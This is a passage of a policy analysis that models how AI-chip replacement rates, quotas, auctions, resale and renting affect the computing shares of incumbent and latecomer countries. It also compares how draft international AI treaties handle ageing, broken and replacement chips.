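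| Annual replacement rate | Time for the gap to halve | Incumbent's units after 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 years | 86 | 83 |
| 4% | 17 years | 77 | 68 |
| 9% | 8 years | 66 | 57 |

The 9 per cent rate, based on Meta's interruptions, is almost certainly too high. At rates closer to the measured ones, chips last longer and the incumbent stays ahead for longer, so an equal split would take decades to bring the two holders' shares close together.

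An equal split does not always lead to equal stocks, either. If the incumbent lost only 1 per cent of its chips a year and the latecomer lost 4 per cent, their stocks would settle at 80 and 20 units respectively, with each losing and receiving 0.8 units a year. An incumbent that repaired its chips well or ran them gently could therefore keep a permanent lead, even under a rule that seems to favour the latecomer.

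The formula also works for other ways of dividing the replacements. If both fleets fail at the same rate and the incumbent receives a fraction s of all replacements, it holds

I(t) = 100s + (90 − 100s)e^(−dt).

Each holder's share of the chips moves towards its share of new chips, at a speed set by the failure rate. When s is 0.9, the shares stay the same, just as they would if each holder replaced its own losses. When s is zero, the latecomer gets every new chip, but the two would still take 59 years to draw level at a replacement rate of 1 per cent, or 15 years at 4 per cent.

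### A yearly quota of better chips

A production cap can let the total number of chips grow, so the latecomer may not have to wait for old chips to break. Suppose the two holders start with 100 chips, each with one unit of computing power, and the treaty allows 10 new ones a year. Chips made in the first year are as powerful as the old ones, those made in each later year are better by a fixed percentage, and none fail.

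This quota would be a severe cut. In the open market, new chips have recently taken less than a year to exceed the total capacity of all the old ones. Under the quota, they would take five years if chips improved by 35 per cent a year, with yearly additions of 10, 13.5, 18.2, 24.6 and 33.2 units, a total of 99.5. AI 2027 used that rate for chip efficiency, but a treaty might well slow improvement. With no improvement, or with a quota that counted H100-equivalents, new capacity would take ten years to match the old.

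The next table shows the incumbent's share if the holders split the quota equally, and if the incumbent buys all of it.

| Yearly improvement per chip | New capacity matches old | Equal split: share after 5 years | Equal split: share after 10 years | Incumbent buys all: share after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 years | 77% | 70% | 95% |
| 35% | 5 years | 70% | 56% | 98% |
| 60% | Just over 4 years | 65% | 52% | 99% |

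With an equal split, both holders gain the same number of units, so the incumbent stays 80 units ahead. At the start, that lead is eight times the latecomer's stock. After ten years of 35 per cent improvement, the incumbent has 363 units and the latecomer 283, so the lead is only 28 per cent of the latecomer's stock.

The latecomer catches up quickly here because the total grows more than sixfold. A treaty meant to limit computing power could hardly allow that much growth. Counting capacity strictly would keep the total low, but it would also preserve the incumbent's share for longer. The treaty could ease this conflict by giving the latecomer more than half of the quota.

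If the treaty auctioned the quota, each holder's share would depend on who had the most money and the strongest reason to spend it. The incumbent's 90 units would earn about nine times as much as the latecomer's 10. If each holder spent the same proportion of its earnings on new chips, the incumbent would buy 90 per cent of the quota and its share would not change. It might bid more to keep chips from a rival.

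A latecomer could also have reason to bid high, because an extra chip may be worth more to a holder that has few, and it may have money from other sources. OpenAI owns very little of the hardware it uses, but it committed about $50 billion to computing power for 2026, according to Epoch AI. A government could also subsidise its companies' bids.

An auction would probably favour incumbents at first, though not necessarily the same ones every year. Today's market also sells chips largely to those who can pay, and the five American hyperscalers have been increasing their share of the world's computing power. But in the quarter ending in January 2026, Nvidia's other customers led the growth in its data-centre sales, according to Epoch AI, and the hyperscalers accounted for only slightly over half of the revenue.

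### Minimum scale, resale, renting and past use

The scenarios treat every unit as equally useful, but a frontier training run needs a large number of chips working together. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that the leading AI supercomputers had more than 100,000 chips. The largest site reached 300,000 H100-equivalents in June 2025, and Epoch AI finds that the record capacity has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

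Chip failures can leave the latecomer with too few chips for a frontier run even if each holder's share stays the same. Suppose a run needs at least 300,000 H100-equivalents, and the latecomer starts with 400,000 and the incumbent with 3.6 million. If 4 per cent of each holder's chips fail each year and neither replaces them, the latecomer drops below the minimum after about seven years and the incumbent after about sixty.

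The incumbent's chips are also divided among companies, so its national total can overstate the computing power available to any one of them. At the end of 2025, OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.6 million and Anthropic 1.2 million, according to Epoch AI. Chinese companies owned about 1.2 million, or 1.8 million including smuggled chips. If China's government had made its companies pool their chips, a single Chinese project could have had about as much computing power as the largest American developer. The United States could also pool its companies' chips, which would put it far ahead again.

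Resale would let a rich latecomer catch up without any new production. To reach 50 units, it would have to buy 40 from the incumbent. If the world stock were 20 million H100-equivalents, those 40 units would be 8 million H100-equivalents. At $18,500 each, the price of a used H100 in March 2026, they would cost $148 billion. The actual cost would be much higher, because a cap would raise the price and the incumbent might refuse to sell.

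A holder can use more chips than it owns by renting them. If the latecomer rented 20 units from the incumbent, it would use 30 per cent of the computing power while owning 10 per cent. Most independent AI developers already depend on rented chips. The counts of Chinese-owned chips leave out those that Chinese companies rent abroad. But renting is much less secure for a latecomer than owning, because the owner or the owner's government can refuse to renew the contract. A replacement rule based on ownership would give the right to new chips to cloud companies such as Microsoft rather than to customers such as OpenAI.

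The incumbent also benefits from the computing it did while its lead was larger. If the holders split replacements equally and 4 per cent of chips fail each year, the incumbent has 77 units after ten years and the latecomer 23, a ratio of about three to one. Over the decade, the incumbent has had 830 unit-years of computing and the latecomer 170, a ratio of nearly five to one.

The work its chips have already done can give the incumbent better models, experimental results and more customers. Some of what it learned would spread as researchers published papers or changed jobs. But if the treaty also banned large training runs and let owners keep using existing models, the latecomer could not lawfully train a model to match the incumbent's by the same methods, however many chips it received.

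## How do treaty proposals treat ageing, broken and replacement chips?

None of the main draft treaties would make the exemption for existing chips expire. The most detailed draft allows a limit on chip production, but its drafters want the limit to leave room for replacing ageing chips. They do not specify who would get the replacements. If the replacements went to the owners of the old chips, those owners could keep their lead however quickly their chips wore out. Negotiators could end the exemption in several ways, but the countries with the most chips would have to agree.

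The most detailed clauses are in two related texts. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a revised version, which they call an agreement. Its clauses do not seem to have changed since. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) still describes the November text, and the July 2026 conference version refers readers to the full paper for the clauses.

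### Broken chips that count as working

Both drafts require each member to keep a register of its clusters larger than 16 H100-equivalents and update it at least every 90 days. The register lists the location, type and number of chips, with serial numbers where available. It does not have to list the chips' ages, which would be necessary to enforce an age limit.

A broken chip counts as a working one until the treaty's technical body certifies its destruction. Owners may not destroy chips without supervision, and they need permission to salvage or sell the parts. Without these rules, an owner could report 1,000 working chips as broken and move them to a secret site. But certification would be a lot of work. A holder that has a million chips and replaces 1 per cent of them a year would accumulate about 2,500 broken chips between updates, and neither draft sets a deadline for certifying them.

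The rule also keeps a cluster under supervision as its chips fail. The 128 used V100s in the DumpsterCluster have a combined 16-bit speed of 16,000 trillion operations a second, just above the 15,840 trillion that the book's draft allows an unsupervised cluster. If two cards failed, the other 126 would be below the limit, but the failed ones would still count towards it. The November agreement also covers any cluster with more than 1,280 GB of memory. Under that rule, the DumpsterCluster would remain covered until its owners had certified that 48 cards had been destroyed.

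The restriction on salvage would probably make the exempted stock wear out sooner. If production stopped, owners would want to repair machines with parts from broken ones, but they would need the technical body's permission.

### How the replacement clause could cancel the sunset

Both drafts restrict sales of chipmaking equipment more strictly than sales of chips. *If Anyone Builds It* explains that selling chips to a country affects its AI capacity only briefly, because chips typically last "only a few years", whereas a factory could supply the country with chips for much longer. The concern is that a country might join the treaty, build up its own chip industry and then leave.

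The assumption that chips have short lives is fairly reassuring when a country leaves the treaty. Both drafts presume that non-members will be refused sales, so any chips the country kept would age without replacements. Members, however, could replace theirs. Article VI of the November agreement lets its governing council limit the yearly production of AI chips, but such limits should allow "replacement of aging chips and modest expansion for approved applications". An incumbent's original chips might therefore all be gone in four years while its computing power stayed the same.

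The clause also permits more production if chips have short lives. Keeping the world stock at 40 million H100-equivalents, roughly the total in September 2026, would take 10 million new ones a year if chips lasted four years, but only 4 million if they lasted ten. If the council assumed a four-year life but chips lasted ten years, the stock would grow to 100 million within a decade.

The agreement would itself make the assumption less accurate. Article VIII restricts research into faster or more efficient AI chips and into better ways of making them. These restrictions would slow obsolescence and so probably lengthen chips' economic lives.

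The word "aging" is also ambiguous. It could cover a five-year-old chip that still works, and the clause does not require owners to scrap the chips they replace. An owner with a million H100-equivalents could replace 100,000 of them, keep the old ones in declared facilities and end up with 1.1 million. Negotiators could prevent this by requiring a destruction certificate for equal capacity before each new chip is released.

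### Who would receive the replacements

The replacement clause covers total production and does not specify who gets the replacements. Other parts of the agreement suggest that they would be sold on the market, because chip sales between members have a "presumption of approval". Incumbents would then probably buy most of them. A latecomer would also struggle to start making its own chips, because buying chipmaking equipment from another member requires the unanimous approval of the governing council, whose initial members are the United States and China.

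The book's draft has no production limit, and therefore no replacement clause. It would stop production only at factories that inspectors could not monitor, and members could otherwise buy as many chips as they liked. Latecomers might find it easier to change the rules, because a council of 15 countries would decide most matters by majority vote.

In the Pause Button paper, Al Ramiah and colleagues propose production quotas for chipmakers. They draw on examples such as the yearly quotas that the US Drug Enforcement Administration sets for controlled drugs, based on how much it expects legitimate users to need. Governments could change the chip quotas as demand, risks or stockpiles changed. The paper does not specify whether the quotas should allow for replacing worn-out chips, or who would receive the replacements.

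The same paper proposes separate quotas for individual buyers, which would reflect "safety, geopolitical, and developmental considerations". An international council could use these to favour latecomers, although the paper does not suggest specific shares. The quotas are part of its export controls, so they apply only to chips that cross a border. An American company buying American-made chips would presumably be unaffected.

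| | If Anyone Builds It | Scher and colleagues | Al Ramiah and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on production | None, if inspectors can monitor the factory | Optional yearly limit | Quotas for chipmakers |
| Replacing old chips | No rule | The limit should allow it | No rule |
| Who receives new chips | Any member that buys them | Any member that buys them | Quotas for foreign buyers, no rule for domestic ones |
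| Broken chips | Count as working until certified destroyed | Count as working until certified destroyed | No rule |

Few other proposals limit production. *How to Catch a GPU* compares eight proposals from 2024 and 2025 and finds production caps in only two, the November agreement and the Pause Button paper. Newer work from MIRI does not settle who would receive replacements either. Barnett's (2026) summary of the agreement's main elements in *The Closing Window* includes the tracking of new chips, but not a limit on how many chips factories may make.

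### Does a repair count as production?

The November agreement defines an AI chip as an integrated circuit designed mainly for AI calculations. The production limit does not cover power supplies, cooling and networking equipment, which belong to a broader category, "AI hardware". On a plain reading, an owner could therefore move an old processor to a new circuit board without using up any of the limit, but a new processor would count as a new chip even on an old board.

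Memory is a harder case because it shares a package with the processor, so a workshop that fitted new memory to an old processor would do some of the same work as a chip factory. The agreement would have inspectors monitor the manufacture of this memory and the packaging of chips, but it leaves the exact definitions to an annex.

If repairs did not count as production, owners could replace every part except the processor, and the exemption would last as long as the processors did. Counting every repair would end the exemption sooner, but inspectors would have to watch every workshop, and owners might have to scrap good processors because of a cheap faulty part like Titan's resistor. The best compromise is probably to treat the processor as the chip and give each one a permanent identity number. Owners could then repair the rest freely, much as owners of old machine guns can replace everything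 but the receiver.

Scher and colleagues have another concern about repair, which is that someone could fix broken chips for use at an unmonitored site. To prevent this, they suggest that governments buy broken chips at a reduced price and certify their destruction. They also want the authorities to include repair firms when they monitor the black market.

### Buying ahead of the cut-off date

If a treaty exempts every chip that exists when it takes effect, buyers have a reason to stock up beforehand. Barnett warns that governments expecting a ban might stockpile chips to keep some AI capability outside the monitoring system. Buyers might also stock up openly, because registering more chips could entitle them to more replacements.

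Delaying the cap would greatly enlarge the exempted stock, even without a rush to buy chips before it began. If sales of computing power keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the world total will rise from about 42 million H100-equivalents in September 2026 to about 107 million a year later. Chip factories take years to build, so a rush would affect who got the chips more than how many were made. The richest buyers would probably get most of them, leaving latecomers even further behind when the cap began.

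A holder could also inflate its stock with obsolete chips. About eight V100s make one H100-equivalent under the November agreement's definition. They would cost about $475 at $60 each, compared with $18,500 for a used H100. If the treaty later let the holder replace the V100s with equal capacity, the holder could exchange nearly worthless cards for new chips. Even V100s that no longer work might qualify, because broken chips are counted as working.

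Negotiators could prevent much of this by choosing a cut-off date before buyers knew about the treaty. Scher and colleagues want authorities to trace chips through several years of sales records, and authorities could use the same records to check who owned which chips on the cut-off date. But companies that lawfully bought chips after that date would object, especially if they had already built data centres for them.

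A less disruptive option is to subtract late purchases from future allowances. A holder that bought 2 million H100-equivalents after the cut-off would keep them but give up its next 2 million replacements. This would not work for hidden chips. Barnett thinks tracking new production is considerably easier than finding chips that manufacturers have already sold, which is a good reason to start tracking before negotiations begin.

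### Fixed retirement dates

A treaty could require owners to retire every exempted chip at a certain age, such as six years. The register would have to include each chip's date of manufacture, and inspectors would certify its destruction when it reached that age.

Forced retirement could cost owners of existing chips a lot, because a cap makes old chips more valuable. If production stopped and rental prices stayed level, a two-year-old H100 might earn about $7,600 a year after running costs. If it had to be retired after three more years when it could have run for eight, its owner would lose about $38,000. For a million such chips, the loss would be about $38 billion.

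A six-year age limit would waste chips that still work. Some supporters of a treaty might accept that waste, since smaller stocks would mean more warning if a country broke the agreement. Most of the world's chips are new, so the limit would also remove little capacity at first and could then remove more than half of it in the sixth year alone. Negotiators could avoid such a sudden loss by giving chips of the same age different retirement dates.

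Retirement dates would not help latecomers if incumbents could replace what they retired, as navies could under the Washington Naval Treaty.

### Allowances that shrink each year

A treaty could instead limit each holder's computing power and lower the limits over time. This would help latecomers only if the incumbent's limit fell by a larger percentage than theirs, or if theirs rose.

Suppose an incumbent has 90 units of computing power and a latecomer has 10, and the treaty moves both limits to 50 over ten years. The incumbent's total has to fall by 4 units in the first year. If 4 per cent of its chips fail that year, it loses 3.6 units and has to give up only 0.4 units of working chips. If 1 per cent fail, it has to give up 3.1 units.

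The incumbent could sell those chips to the latecomer instead of scrapping them. It would earn some money but lose its lead within a decade. The United States would probably object that it was strengthening a rival, which would be harder to answer than a complaint about cost. The United States might accept a smaller change, such as a final split of 70 to 30.

### Replacements for latecomers

Incumbents could keep every chip they have until it breaks, while all or most new chips go to holders with small stocks. Incumbents would lose only the right to buy replacements. But at low failure rates, a small holder could need decades to match the incumbents' stocks, even if it received every replacement.

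If each destroyed chip entitled a latecomer to a new one, incumbents would have a reason not to report failures. They could store dead chips indefinitely without requesting destruction certificates, and under the existing drafts those chips would still count as working. A schedule fixed in advance would avoid this, for example by giving latecomers a million H100-equivalents a year regardless of how many old chips had failed.

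The treaty would also have to restrict resale. Otherwise a latecomer short of money could sell its new chips to the incumbent, and the presumption of approval would make such sales easy. Latecomers might object that the restriction made their chips less valuable than the incumbent's.

### Licences that lapse

Al Ramiah and colleagues describe a licence that allows a chip to do a certain amount of computation. The chip then stops or slows down until an outside authority renews the licence. The licence works without an internet connection. They propose it to control dangerous training, but the authority could also end an exemption by refusing to renew old chips' licences after a certain date.

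An H100 running at half its peak 16-bit speed performs about 1.6 × 10^22 operations a year, so a licence for 10^22 operations would last about eight months. An idle chip would not use up its allowance, so the treaty would need an expiry date as well as a limit on operations.

Existing chips would need modification. Al Ramiah and colleagues think a change to the chips' built-in software could be ready within a year, but that skilled attackers might defeat it. Scher and colleagues hope that inspectors who were already tracking the chips could retrofit stronger controls in one to two years. Scher and colleagues also mention that one way to discourage withdrawal is to use chips that need several countries' approval to keep running, but they chose to leave this out of their draft.

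An incumbent would lose the same income from lapsed licences as from a retirement date. A rival might also block renewals early, perhaps shutting down services that hospitals or banks relied on. A lapsed licence leaves the chip intact, though, so members could switch it on again if they changed the rules. This avoids some of the waste but makes the sunset less secure, because an incumbent that left the treaty might find a way to restart its chips.

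### Paid buy-outs

An international fund could buy exempted chips and either destroy them or transfer them to latecomers. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments buy chips from willing sellers, but in order to move the chips into monitored sites. Al Ramiah and colleagues, discussing production limits, cite the American farm law of 1933, under which the government paid farmers to grow less.

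Incumbents would lose the least under this rule because they could refuse a price that was too low. Whoever financed the fund would bear the cost. At March 2026 prices, a million used H100s would have cost about $18.5 billion, or about $18,500 each. If production halted, however, the two-year-old H100 in the earlier example might earn about $60,800 over the rest of its life, and an owner who expected that would want far more than $18,500 for it. The fund would therefore do best to agree prices before the cap took effect.

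Owners would also offer their worst chips first, so if the fund paid the same for every chip, it would mostly receive old ones close to failing. Paying by computing power and remaining life would help, but inspectors would have to test the chips. Poorer countries might object to paying the world's richest companies, especially if the fund destroyed what it bought.

### Would incumbents sign?

Buy-outs and a fixed schedule of new chips for latecomers seem the easiest rules for incumbents to accept, because neither forces them to give up working chips. The schedule takes effect slowly, so the fund could also buy chips from incumbents to speed up the process. Retirement dates and lapsing licences would end the exemption more reliably, but an incumbent might prefer no treaty to either rule.

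Under the November agreement, the United States and China would both have to approve any production limit or amendment. China has far fewer chips than the United States, so it could refuse to approve a limit unless it received a larger share of new chips. Refusing might not be very effective, because without a limit American companies would probably keep buying most of the world's AI chips.
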